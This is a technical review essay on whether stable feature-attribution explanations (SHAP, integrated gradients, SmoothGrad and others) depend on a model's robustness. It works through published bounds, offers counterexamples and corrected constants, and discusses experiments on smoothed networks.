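# Whether a stable explanation requires a robust model

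## What it means for an explanation or a model to be stable

A neural network that classifies images computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The computation uses millions of learned numbers, too many for anyone to read a reason from them, so researchers have developed methods that explain a single prediction after the fact. Many of these methods produce an attribution, which gives each input feature (each pixel, for an image) a number for its contribution to the model's output. The numbers can be drawn over the image as a heatmap.

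Almost everyone who uses such a heatmap assumes it applies to more than one exact arrangement of pixels. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *What Makes a Good Explanation?* that users apply an explanation to other inputs that look similar to them, and may make wrong decisions if it does not hold there. A pathologist who sees one region of a slide highlighted as the reason for "malignant" expects the same region to be highlighted on a slide that looks identical and gets the same diagnosis.

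Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (published at AAAI in 2019), showed how badly that expectation can fail. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small pretrained classifier, labelled correctly. For each one, they searched for an altered copy that kept the same predicted label and changed no pixel value by more than a fixed amount ε. The search took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that pushed the attribution furthest from the original. For comparison, they also moved every pixel up or down by ε at random.

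With the random noise at ε = 8, on a pixel scale that conventionally runs from 0 to 255, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three attribution methods tested. The deliberate search did much more damage. In one case it shifted the heatmap of a correctly classified trailer truck onto the cloud above the truck.

Two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 224 by 224 image would share about 2 percent of their pixels, so an overlap of 30 percent means that a good deal of the attribution survived. Ghorbani and colleagues also report that random noise mostly preserved the overall shape of the heatmap while it reshuffled individual pixels. Only the deliberate search moved the heatmap as a whole.

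They argued that if the gradients at an image and a nearly identical altered copy differ wildly, the fault lies with the network rather than the attribution methods. Each gradient is correct for the image where it is computed.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, put a number on the problem. Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution of input $x$. They search a small neighbourhood of $x$ for the point $y$ that makes this ratio largest:

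$$\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2}{\|x-y\|_2}$$

"On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods" measures the stability of explanations with a local version of the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in a function's output to change in its input. A small constant means a smooth function. The paper tests seven explanation methods on tables of data, handwritten digits and photographs, and finds most of them unstable. For two nearly identical photographs, a classifier gave the class "bull mastiff" probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the gradient heatmaps were clearly different. On a toy data set with two features, explanations of a linear classifier were stable, while explanations of a small neural network varied a lot between neighbouring points. The paper ends with the question of whether we should expect stable explanations from a model that is not itself robust.

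### Six ways to attribute a prediction

Let $f(x)$ be the score of the class of interest at the input $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$. The attribution $\phi(x)$ is a vector with one entry per feature. Several methods also need a baseline $x'$, an input that represents the absence of features, such as a black image. Six methods come up often. The formulas below follow the notation of Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

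- The input gradient is the vector of derivatives, $\phi_i=\partial f/\partial x_i$. It measures how fast the score would react to a tiny change in each feature at this exact point.
- Integrated gradients average the derivative along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiply by the distance covered: $\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha$, where $g_i(\alpha)$ is the derivative of $f$ with respect to feature $i$ at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from $x'$ to $x$. The entries add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property known as completeness.
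- SHAP borrows the Shapley value from game theory: reveal the features one by one in random order, keep reference values in place of the hidden ones, and average how much each feature moves the output when its turn comes. An exact answer takes about $2^d$ evaluations, so programs usually estimate it from a sample.
- Occlusion replaces one feature or one patch with its baseline value and records how far the score drops. Everything else in the input stays as it was.
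- LIME runs the model on random variants of the input with parts switched off, and fits a linear model to the results that gives closer variants more weight. The coefficients of the linear model are the attribution.
- Grad-CAM takes the last convolutional layer of an image network, whose feature maps are coarse grids that mark where a learned pattern occurs, and weights each map by the average gradient of the score with respect to it. The positive part of the weighted sum, stretched to the size of the image, is the heatmap.

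The input gradient and integrated gradients are gradient-based explanations because they need derivatives of $f$ with respect to the input. SHAP, occlusion and LIME on images are removal-based because they only compare outputs at masked inputs, so the proofs about their stability start from the model's outputs rather than its gradient. Grad-CAM does not fit neatly into either family because it multiplies gradients by internal activations.

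A product of two features shows how much the choice of method matters. Take $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). The input gradient is (1, 1). Integrated gradients and exact SHAP both give (½, ½). Occlusion gives (1, 1), which adds up to 2 although the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey show that moving the baseline to (1, 0) changes the integrated gradients to (0, 1). An explanation is unstable only when one method with one baseline gives very different results at two neighbouring inputs. The differences here are not instability, because different methods and baselines measure different things about the same prediction.

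### Measuring how far an explanation moves

The plainest measure is the largest distance between the explanation at $x$ and any explanation in a small ball around it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, call it max-sensitivity:

$$\max_{\|y-x\|\le r}\ \|\phi(y)-\phi(x)\|$$

Max-sensitivity is never larger than $r$ times the local Lipschitz ratio, so a small ratio guarantees a small max-sensitivity, but a small max-sensitivity does not guarantee a small ratio. Many networks use the ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. These networks are functions made of linear pieces that meet at kinks. The gradient jumps between two points on either side of a kink, however close they are, so the ratio can grow without bound while the jump stays modest.

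Both measures are defined by a maximum that nobody can compute exactly for a large network. A search may miss the worst neighbour, so its result is a lower bound. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola allowed 200 evaluations per input for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. They still found that model-agnostic methods like these two were more prone to instability than gradient-based ones. The smaller budget does not explain this result, because it can only make a method look more stable. Random sampling might explain part of it, since two runs of LIME on the same image can give different explanations, and the ratio does not separate that noise from a real response to the changed input.

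Other measures ignore the sizes of the importance scores and compare only their order. Top-k overlap is the share of the k most important features that remain in the top k after the change. Spearman's rank correlation, the measure in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024), compares the two complete rankings. Kendall's rank correlation, which *Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) uses alongside top-k overlap, counts how many pairs of features keep their order.

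Distance measures and rank measures of stability can disagree. Suppose an attribution over two features goes from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51). The distance is a negligible 0.03, but the ranking has reversed. If the attribution instead goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.6, 0.4), the distance is fifteen times as large, yet the explanation is perfectly stable by every rank measure. For much the same reason, a heatmap with thousands of nearly tied pixels will score very poorly on top-k overlap, which is another reason to be cautious about the 30 percent figure.

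Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, divide the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's output scores or internal activations, rather than by the change in the input. If an explanation changes a lot because the model's outputs or activations did, this measure rates it as only mildly unstable, whereas the Lipschitz ratio attributes all of the instability to the explanation.

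Most experiments compare an input only with neighbours that have the same predicted label. Noppel and Wressnegger explain why in *SoK*, their survey of attacks on explanations. If the label changes from "dog" to "cat", the user is asking about a different decision and should get a different heatmap. However, only four of the nine earlier works in their hierarchy of definitions include this same-label condition in their formulas. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola leave it out of their ratio, although in their text they mention changes too subtle to alter the prediction much. Agarwal and colleagues add the condition when they restate the formula.

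If a stability measure doesn't require neighbouring inputs to receive the same prediction, some of the neighbours lie across a decision boundary, and a model with few boundaries nearby scores better even if its explanations are no better. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) similarly argues that measures built on adversarial attacks depend on the model's own resistance to attack.

*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes a stricter definition of stability from the literature, which considers only small variations in unimportant features. This definition is hard to apply because the explanation is supposed to identify which features are unimportant.

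Explanation stability, then, is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction stays the same.

### Three things people mean by a robust model

The terminology for models is no more consistent. Subhash and colleagues complain that papers use the same term for different quantities and different terms for the same quantity. "Robust model," for example, can mean any of the following.

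| Property | Condition for every $y$ close to $x$ |
|---|---|
| The label holds (prediction robustness) | the highest-scoring class at $y$ is the same as at $x$ |
| The score changes slowly | $\lvert f(y)-f(x)\rvert \le L\,\lVert y-x\rVert$ with a small $L$ |
| The gradient changes slowly | $\lVert\nabla f(y)-\nabla f(x)\rVert \le \beta\,\lVert y-x\rVert$ with a small $\beta$ |

A model's label is stable around an input if its scores change slowly and the winning class has a large enough lead. Suppose the winning class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$ and no score changes by more than $L$ per unit of distance. Over a distance $r$, the winner's score can fall by at most $Lr$ and the runner-up's can rise by at most $Lr$, so the label holds for every $r$ below $m/(2L)$. A stable label puts a much weaker limit on the scores, since the probability of "dog" can vary between 0.55 and 0.99 across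 the neighbourhood without changing the label.

A model's gradient can also change quickly when its score changes slowly. Consider a model with one feature, $f(x)=x+0.01\sin(100x)$, that predicts "yes" when the score is positive. The score always stays within 0.01 of a straight line, and near $x=5$ it is far from the point where the label would flip. The derivative is $1+\cos(100x)$, which falls from 2 to 0 over a distance of about 0.03. This classifier is very robust by the usual standards, but its input gradient implies that the feature is important at one point and irrelevant right next to it.

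The opposite case is a steep linear model. Its gradient is the same everywhere, so the gradient explanation is perfectly stable, but a small change to an input near the decision boundary can flip the label. Ghorbani and colleagues note that an attack on a gradient explanation needs some non-linearity. They also compared, for 1,000 small photographs, the direction in which the score changes fastest with the direction in which the explanation changes fastest. The two directions coincide in the simplest non-linear model but can be at right angles in deeper networks, so a change to the image can greatly alter the explanation while barely affecting the prediction.

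All three properties concern one fixed model and two inputs. Retraining stability concerns whether the explanation for a single input stays similar when the network is retrained with another random seed or slightly different data. *On the Robustness of Explanations of Deep Neural Network Models*, a survey by Jyoti, Ganesh and colleagues (2022), lists stability for similar inputs separately from reproducibility across training runs.

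Stability under small input changes and stability across training runs are independent. Suppose two features are always equal in the training data. One training run may settle on $f=x_1$ and the next on $f=x_2$, which fit the data equally well. Both models are linear with a gentle slope, so their scores change slowly with the input and their gradients are constant. Yet the attributions are (1, 0) for the first model and (0, 1) for the second, and making the models smoother in the input would not prevent this difference.

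### Two claims in the word "requires"

Saying that a stable explanation requires a robust model conflates two claims that need different evidence. The sufficiency claim is that making a model robust will make its explanations stable, and the necessity claim is that explanations cannot be stable unless the model is robust. A training experiment in which robust networks have more stable heatmaps than ordinary ones supports sufficiency. It doesn't test necessity, because a better explanation method might have made the ordinary networks' heatmaps just as stable.

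Taken literally, the claims that a robust model is sufficient and that it is necessary for a stable explanation are both false. An explainer that returns random numbers is unstable on every model, however smooth, so a robust model is not sufficient for explainers in general. Agarwal and colleagues include such an explainer in their tests as a control. A robust model is not necessary either, because an explainer that returns the same vector for every input has zero max-sensitivity, a zero Lipschitz ratio and perfect top-k overlap on any network. Yeh and colleagues call this optimum "vacuous", and Noppel and Wressnegger dismiss the demand that all explanations be identical as useless in practice.

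So the necessity claim is worth arguing about only for explanations that are faithful, meaning that they describe accurately what the model computes. Yeh and colleagues measure the lack of faithfulness as infidelity. Change the input by some vector $I$, use the attribution to predict how far the score will fall, and compare the prediction with the actual fall:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(I^{\top}\phi(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\right)^2\right]$$

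A constant explainer does badly here unless the model is linear, in which case the constant vector of weights is exactly right. It also violates completeness, because attributions that must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$ cannot all stay the same when $f(x)$ changes.

A drawback of this repair is that faithfulness depends on which changes $I$ to the input are considered. Yeh and colleagues prove that for tiny changes to one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is the input gradient. For the removal of single features, the lowest-infidelity explanation multiplied by the input is occlusion, and for the removal of random groups of features with suitable weights, it is SHAP. If a network's gradient varied sharply between similar inputs while its outputs on masked inputs hardly changed, its gradient explanation would be unstable and its SHAP explanation stable, yet each would be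 faithful to the behaviour it describes.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola thought that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a model wants to see every influence on the output, including the erratic ones. Someone who wants to learn about the phenomenon behind the data should look for what the model uses consistently across a neighbourhood of inputs. They suggested that this person may need an explanation that is more stable than the model.

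## The view that explanations inherit the model's instability

The claim that a stable explanation requires a robust model starts from faithfulness. If a model treats two nearly identical inputs differently, a faithful explanation has to differ as well. Subhash and colleagues conclude from this that explaining a sensitive model directly has little value, and that the natural strategy is to make the model robust first. They accept that an explanation can be more sensitive than its model, but they read all the findings in the literature as tying the explanation's sensitivity to the model's. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2024) calls on the field to build models with explanation in mind from the start. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) concludes that the robustness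 of a removal-based attribution "in some sense reduces to model robustness".

Tan and Tian (2023) state the view most generally in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*. Their theorem is that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model gives robust explanations "for free". For other models they propose smoothing with a kernel, which can make the explanation less faithful. They report supporting experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

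Subhash and colleagues restate the theorem as a comparison, saying that robust models always produce more robust explanations than non-robust ones. They list Tan and Tian among the researchers who call an explanation robust when its Lipschitz ratio stays below a chosen threshold. Khan and colleagues add that the theorem classifies models only as robust or non-robust.

A theorem like this can't hold for every explainer, as the random one shows. It also can't hold for every meaning of "robust", because the wavy model $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the straight line $3x$, yet only the straight line has a stable input gradient. The claim therefore needs a separate proof for each family of explainers and each property of the model. The proof is easiest for removal-based explanations, because they use only the model's outputs.

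### Why SHAP values move slowly on a smooth model

Khan and colleagues replace the worst case with a probability. Draw two inputs $x$ and $y$ from the data, and keep the pair if they lie within a distance $r$ of each other. The astuteness of an explainer is the probability that the two explanations differ by at most $\lambda$ times the distance between the inputs:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=\Pr\left[\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_p\le\lambda\,\|x-y\|_p\ \Big|\ \|x-y\|_p\le r\right]$$

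Here $p$ selects the kind of distance, and $p=2$ is ordinary straight-line distance. Likewise, a model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$ if $|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\|x-y\|_p$ for at least a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the nearby pairs. A network with a few steep places can meet this condition with a small $L$, as long as few pairs of real inputs fall there.

Their main theorem concerns exact SHAP values. If the model is probabilistically Lipschitz with constant $L$, then the astuteness of SHAP is at least $1-\beta$ for $\lambda=2\,d^{1/p}L$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\beta$ equals $\alpha$ or is somewhat larger. The proof is easiest to follow when the constant $L$ holds for all pairs of inputs, so that $\alpha=0$.

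Write $x_S$ for the input that keeps the features in the set $S$ and has the baseline value, here zero, everywhere else. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the differences that this feature makes:

$$\phi_i(x)=\sum_{S\not\ni i} w_S\left[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)\right]$$

The weights $w_S$ are positive and add up to 1.

1. Subtract the same formula for $y$ and regroup the terms, so that each bracket compares two inputs with the same mask:

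$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(y)=\sum_{S\not\ni i} w_S\left(\left[f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(y_{S\cup\{i\}})\right]-\left[f(x_S)-f(y_S)\right]\right)$$

2. Masking two inputs in the same way can't move them further apart, because the hidden features become equal. Each square bracket is therefore at most $L\|x-y\|_p$ in size.
3. The two brackets together contribute at most $2L\|x-y\|_p$. A weighted average of such terms has the same limit, so no single attribution moves by more than $2L\|x-y\|_p$.
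4. If each of $d$ entries moves by at most that much, the whole vector moves by at most $d^{1/p}$ times as much:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_p\le 2\,d^{1/p}L\,\|x-y\|_p$$

Occlusion has the same bound, since each of its attributions is also a difference between two outputs. RISE scores a feature by the model's average output over random masks that keep the feature. Its bound is half as large because it averages outputs instead of differences, although Khan and colleagues prove this only for $\alpha=0$. These bounds don't apply to LIME on tabular data, which may sort feature values into bins.

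Suppose a model has four features and $L=3$, and the input moves a straight-line distance of 0.1. Then the score changes by at most 0.3, each SHAP value by at most 0.6, and the whole explanation by at most $2\times\sqrt4\times3\times0.1=1.2$.

### How loose the bound is

A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 features. With the same $L$ and the same move of 0.1, the bound on the explanation rises to about 33, while the score still can't change by more than 0.3.

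For a linear model, the bound can be about 6,000 times too large. If all 3,072 features have the same weight and $L=3$, each weight is about 0.054. With a baseline of zero, each SHAP value is the weight times the feature, so moving the input by 0.1 changes the explanation by about 0.0054.

Much of the excess comes from step 4, which allows every attribution to move by its maximum at once, although SHAP values can't do that. Let $D(S)=f(x_S)-f(y_S)$ be the difference between the two outputs under the mask $S$. Its size is at most $L\|x-y\|_2$. Revealing features in random order is equivalent to giving each a random arrival time between 0 and 1. When feature $i$ arrives at time $q$, every other feature is already present with probability $q$, independently. Let $g_i(q)$ be the average change in $D$ when feature $i$ arrives at time $q$. The change in the SHAP value of feature $i$ is the average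 of $g_i(q)$ over all $q$.

For a fixed $q$, the covariance between $D$ and the presence of feature $i$ is $q(1-q)\,g_i(q)$. Because the features are present or absent independently, their squared correlations with $D$ add up to at most 1. This gives

$$\sum_i g_i(q)^2\le\frac{L^2\|x-y\|_2^2}{q(1-q)}$$

Taking the square root and averaging over $q$ gives

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\le\pi L\,\|x-y\|_2$$

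The number of features has dropped out. For the photograph, the limit falls from 33 to 0.94.

Occlusion allows no such improvement. If every feature is well away from its baseline value, the output of a model with slope $L$ can rise by $L\|x-y\|_2$ at the full input and fall by nearly as much at each of the $d$ inputs with one feature missing. All $d$ attributions then rise by almost $2L\|x-y\|_2$. Lin and colleagues note that the standard proof can't be used to distinguish SHAP from occlusion, but occlusion is much less robust than SHAP by another measure they compute, the spectral norm.

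People who explain images often score patches instead of single pixels, and this also helps. Lin and colleagues divided photographs of this size into patches of 4 by 4 pixels, which leaves 64 features and reduces the factor $\sqrt d$ from 55 to 8.

### Smoothness has to hold on masked inputs too

Step 2 of the proof uses the slope of the model at masked inputs, such as a photograph with half of its pixels blacked out. A model can be smooth on every real photograph and still be steep there. Take two features that always lie between 1 and 2 in real data, a baseline of zero, and the model

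$$f(x_1,x_2)=\sin(1000\,x_1)\cdot\max(0,\,1-x_2)$$

The model outputs zero for every real input, so it is perfectly smooth on real data. Hiding $x_2$ sets it to zero, and the output then follows the sine wave. The exact SHAP values are $\tfrac12\sin(1000x_1)$ for the first feature and $-\tfrac12\sin(1000x_1)$ for the second. Changing $x_1$ by about 0.003 can move each SHAP value from one extreme to the other.

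Khan and colleagues conclude in a lemma about masked inputs that $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$ when very few real inputs have a feature exactly equal to zero. But their proof counts the masked inputs that violate the smoothness condition "in their unmasked form", so it doesn't account for how steep the model is at the masked inputs themselves. Smoothness on the data is almost no evidence of smoothness at masked inputs if those inputs almost never occur in the data. The sine model meets the lemma's condition with $\alpha=0$, yet its SHAP values are unstable.

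Their theorem for occlusion has the same gap, although they present it as needing no further assumption. The proof assumes, "without loss of generality", that the full output changes more than the masked output. This fails in the sine model, where the full output doesn't change but the second feature's occlusion score is $-\sin(1000x_1)$.

Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the constant $L$ holds everywhere, including at inputs that never occur. They call this assumption mild because most deep networks are chains of layers that each have a finite Lipschitz constant. Such a network has a finite $L$, but it may be very large. For the sine model, $L$ is about 1,000, which makes the guarantee correct but too loose to be useful.

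The condition matters for training models. Limiting the weights limits the slope everywhere, including at half-masked photographs, but smoothing the model only around real photographs may not limit the slope at half-masked ones.

### When the data add instability of their own

A program can hide a feature by replacing it with a fixed baseline, with values drawn from the whole data set (the marginal distribution), or with values that are plausible given the features still visible (the conditional distribution). Lin and colleagues prove bounds for all three. With a fixed baseline or the marginal distribution, the bound for SHAP and occlusion is $2\sqrt d\,L\|x-y\|_2$, as above. With the conditional distribution, $L+2BM$ replaces $L$, where $B$ is the largest size of the model's output and $M$ measures how fast the distribution of plausible values shifts as the visible features change.

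The extra term does not depend on how smooth the model is. In a synthetic test, Lin and colleagues generated labels for four normally distributed features from a logistic model with coefficients 5, 0, 3 and 1. A model with those coefficients has $L\approx1.5$. If two features have a correlation of 0.9 and the others are independent, their formula gives $2BM\approx3.1$, so the data contribute about twice as much to the bound as the model does. As the correlation approaches 1, the bound grows without limit.

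With two perfectly correlated features, the observed change in conditional SHAP values was larger than for the other versions but still finite. Lin and colleagues attribute this mismatch with the theory to a loose inequality in their estimate of $M$. As the theory predicts, stronger correlation still went with less stable conditional explanations. This is a problem for a strict version of the inheritance view, since two explainers applied to the same model can differ in stability because of the data.

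### What smoother networks did in practice

Khan and colleagues trained a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit or no limit on the Lipschitz constant of each layer. Whenever a weight matrix broke the limit, the training procedure brought it back within the limit. They measured the astuteness of SHAP, RISE and CXPlain, a method that simulates the removal of one feature at a time. In all cases astuteness reached 1 at a smaller $\lambda$ when the limit was strong.

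The strong limit reduced test accuracy much more than the weak one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 97.6 percent without a limit, 96.9 percent with the weak limit and 80.9 percent with the strong one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the figures were 49.7, 49.1 and 32.8 percent.

These results don't establish that the heatmaps are steadier. If you divide a model's output by ten, its SHAP values shrink by the same factor and the explainer reaches the same astuteness at a tenth of the $\lambda$, but the heatmaps look exactly the same. Limiting the weights may well both shrink and smooth the scores, and astuteness can't separate the two effects.

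Lin and colleagues have better evidence on this point. They trained networks with increasing amounts of weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that tends to lower the Lipschitz constant. They then added random noise to the inputs and measured how far the attributions moved. SHAP values moved less as weight decay increased, both on a wine-quality data set with 11 features and on MNIST. The trend also appeared when they compared explanations by correlation, which ignores overall scale. They found similar trends for SHAP, occlusion and RISE on larger networks for CIFAR-10 and for ten classes of ImageNet. Accuracy changed little except in the ImageNet experiment, where heavy weight decay reduced it.

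These experiments support the sufficiency claim for removal-based explanations, with two reservations. Lin and colleagues tried at most ten random changes per input, so the results describe typical neighbours, not the worst one a deliberate search could find. As they point out, weight decay also limits the network's curvature as well as its slope, so the experiments can't show which of the two stabilised the explanations.

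The bounds themselves predicted the measured astuteness poorly. For each classifier, Khan and colleagues estimated the share of pairs that satisfied the Lipschitz condition at various values of $L$ and calculated the astuteness that the theorem guarantees at each $\lambda$. They compared the area under that curve with the area under the measured curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives some of their results for SHAP. Switch and Orange Skin are simulated data sets, and Rice contains measurements of rice grains.

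| Classifier and data | Guaranteed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network, Switch | 0.945 | 0.998 |
| Four-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.642 | 0.992 |
| Four-layer network, MNIST | 0.469 | 0.992 |
| Support vector machine, Orange Skin | 0.184 | 0.945 |
| Linear classifier, Rice | 0.800 | 0.968 |
| Support vector machine, Rice | 0.715 | 0.981 |

Measured astuteness was never below the guaranteed value, as the theorem requires. But the guarantees ranged from 0.18 to 0.95 across the classifiers, while the measured values for SHAP were all between 0.93 and 1. On the Rice data, the support vector machine had the lowest guarantee of the four classifiers but the highest measured astuteness. In a direct comparison of the three explainers, RISE was the least astute, even though its bound is half that of the others.

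The experiment shows that SHAP values vary slowly across the data as a whole, but its high measured values are little evidence of the stability that concerned Ghorbani and colleagues, which is between two images that a person can't tell apart. Khan and colleagues set the radius $r$ to the median distance between training points, so about half of all pairs count as neighbours, whatever their labels. Two handwritten digits at that distance are usually quite different drawings.

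### When a jumping score forces the explanation to jump

Everything so far concerns sufficiency. For explanations that satisfy completeness, such as SHAP and integrated gradients, the necessity claim also has a short proof, which gives a minimum for how far the explanation must move. Write down the completeness equation at $x$ and at $y$ with the same baseline, and subtract one from the other. The baseline term disappears:

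$$f(x)-f(y)=\sum_{i=1}^d\left(\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(y)\right)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of $d$ numbers is at most $\sqrt d$ times their Euclidean length, so

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le\sqrt d\,\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2$$

The explanation must therefore move by at least the change in the score divided by $\sqrt d$. If the probability of "dog" rises from 0.55 to 0.95 between two nearly identical photographs, an explanation with four features must move by at least 0.2. This bound holds for every method that satisfies completeness and uses the same baseline for both photographs. Occlusion and the input gradient don't satisfy completeness in general, so the argument doesn't apply to them.

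With 3,072 features, the minimum forced movement falls to 0.007, because the change of 0.4 can spread evenly over all the pixels at 0.00013 each. Nobody would notice such a shift in a heatmap, although the absolute changes still have to add up to at least 0.4.

The proof also depends on the sizes of the attributions. It fails if the user sees only a ranking, or a map that the program has rescaled to a fixed total. Take a model of the form $f(x)=g(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$ with $g(0)=0$ and a baseline of zero. Its integrated gradients are

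$$\phi_i(x)=w_ix_i\cdot\frac{g(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)}{w_1x_1+w_2x_2}$$

so $g$ multiplies both attributions by the same number. Let the weights be 2 and 1, and let $g$ be so steep that the score rises from 0.55 at the input (1, 1) to 0.95 at (1.01, 1). The attributions go from (0.367, 0.183) to (0.635, 0.315), a large move, as completeness demands. Divided by their totals, they go from (0.667, 0.333) to (0.669, 0.331). Someone who looks at the rescaled map sees a stable explanation of a very steep model, and the map correctly shows how the two features share the credit.

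Even for smooth models, the guarantee does not ensure that features keep their ranking. Each SHAP value can move by up to $2L\|x-y\|$, so the proof ensures that two features keep their order only if their attributions differ by more than $4L\|x-y\|$. With $L=3$ and a move of 0.1, they would have to differ by more than 1.2, which exceeds the whole range of a probability. In a photograph whose 3,072 attributions add up to at most 1, most pairs of pixels would have no such guarantee even if $L$ were a hundred times smaller.

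## The view that the explanation method can supply the stability

The input gradient of the wavy model $x+0.01\sin(100x)$ is unstable because it depends on the model's behaviour at one exact point. Researchers who think the explanation method can supply the stability leave the model unchanged and compute the explanation from a neighbourhood of the input. The best-known method of this kind is SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced as a simple way to make gradient heatmaps look sharper.

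### How SmoothGrad works

SmoothGrad needs two settings, the width σ of the noise and the number $n$ of noisy copies.

1. Make $n$ copies of the input $x$. In each copy, add to every feature its own random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
2. Compute the input gradient of the same class score at each copy.
3. Average the $n$ gradients feature by feature.

With $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n$ for the noise vectors, the explanation is

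$$\phi(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^n\nabla f(x+\varepsilon_k)$$

and for large $n$ it approaches the expected gradient $\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)]$.

Averaging the wavy model's derivative, $1+\cos(100x)$, over normal noise with standard deviation σ multiplies the cosine by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$. With σ = 0.01, the smoothed derivative swings between 0.39 and 1.61. With σ = 0.03, about half the length of one wave, it stays between 0.99 and 1.01, so the explanation is stable.

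Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* that if the derivative fluctuates sharply at small scales, its average over nearby points is more informative than its value at one point. This is the usual justification for averaging.

### What the noise guarantees

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues study SmoothGrad and C-LIME, a variant of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME runs the model on the same kind of noisy copies of the input that SmoothGrad uses, and fits an ordinary linear regression to the outputs. Unlike standard LIME, it doesn't sort features into bins, weight the copies by distance or penalise complicated explanations.

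They prove that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same explanation when the number of copies is large. If $a=x+\varepsilon$ is a noisy copy, both converge to

$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_i,f(a))}{\sigma^2}$$

For C-LIME, the expected explanation is the slope of a regression line, which is covariance divided by variance. For SmoothGrad, it is the average derivative, and Stein's lemma shows that this is the same ratio, because the covariance of a normal variable $a_i$ with $f(a)$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the average derivative. So SmoothGrad, which needs derivatives, and C-LIME, which needs only outputs, share every guarantee about the expected explanation.

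Their stability theorem assumes that the model's gradient never exceeds some length $G$. Under that assumption, the Lipschitz constant of each explanation is at most $G/(2\sigma)$.

This constant is too small. A counterexample is $f(x)=|x|$, whose slope is −1 or 1, so $G=1$. The smoothed slope at $x$ is the probability that a noisy copy of $x$ lands to the right of zero minus the probability that it lands to the left, which equals $2\Phi(x/\sigma)-1$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At zero, the smoothed slope rises at a rate of $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma\approx0.8/\sigma$, which is more than the claimed $0.5/\sigma$. The mistake is in a lemma that applies an inequality to the whole area between two probability densities, although the inequality bounds only half that area. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives a correct bound of $G/\sigma$.

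A more direct argument gives the best possible constant. Let $p$ and $q$ be the densities of the noisy copies of $x$ and of $y$. Where the densities agree, they contribute equally to both averages, so only the area between them can make the explanations differ:

$$\|\phi(x)-\phi(y)\|_2\le G\int|p-q|=2G\left(2\Phi\left(\frac{\|x-y\|_2}{2\sigma}\right)-1\right)\le\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|_2$$

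No smaller constant can work, because $|x|$ reaches this one.

The bound depends on the network's slope but not on its curvature. SmoothGrad therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant even on a ReLU network, despite the network's kinks, as long as the slope is bounded. A network ten times as steep needs ten times the noise for the same guarantee. SmoothGrad's stability still depends on the model, but less than the plain gradient's does, because the smoothing removes the need for the model to have limited curvature.

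If the output is a probability, even the slope drops out. The derivative of the smoothed explanation is a symmetric matrix $H$. For any direction $u$ of length 1, with $Z$ standing for the noise along $u$ divided by σ, the covariance formula leads to

$$u^\top H u=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[f(x+\varepsilon)\,(Z^2-1)\right]$$

For an output between 0 and 1, this is largest when the output is 1 wherever $|Z|>1$ and 0 elsewhere. The maximum is about $0.48/\sigma^2$, and swapping the 1s and 0s gives the minimum, about $-0.48/\sigma^2$. So the expected SmoothGrad explanation of a probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most about $0.48/\sigma^2$ on any network, however steep. If a smoothed explanation counts as faithful, this bound refutes the claim that a stable explanation requires a smooth model.

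In practice, nobody computes the expected explanation exactly. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues show that the number of copies needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of $G$. Ten times the gradient requires a hundred times as many copies, so a steep model can still have a stable explanation, but computing it takes many more copies. For C-LIME, the number of copies their guarantee requires also grows with the number of features.

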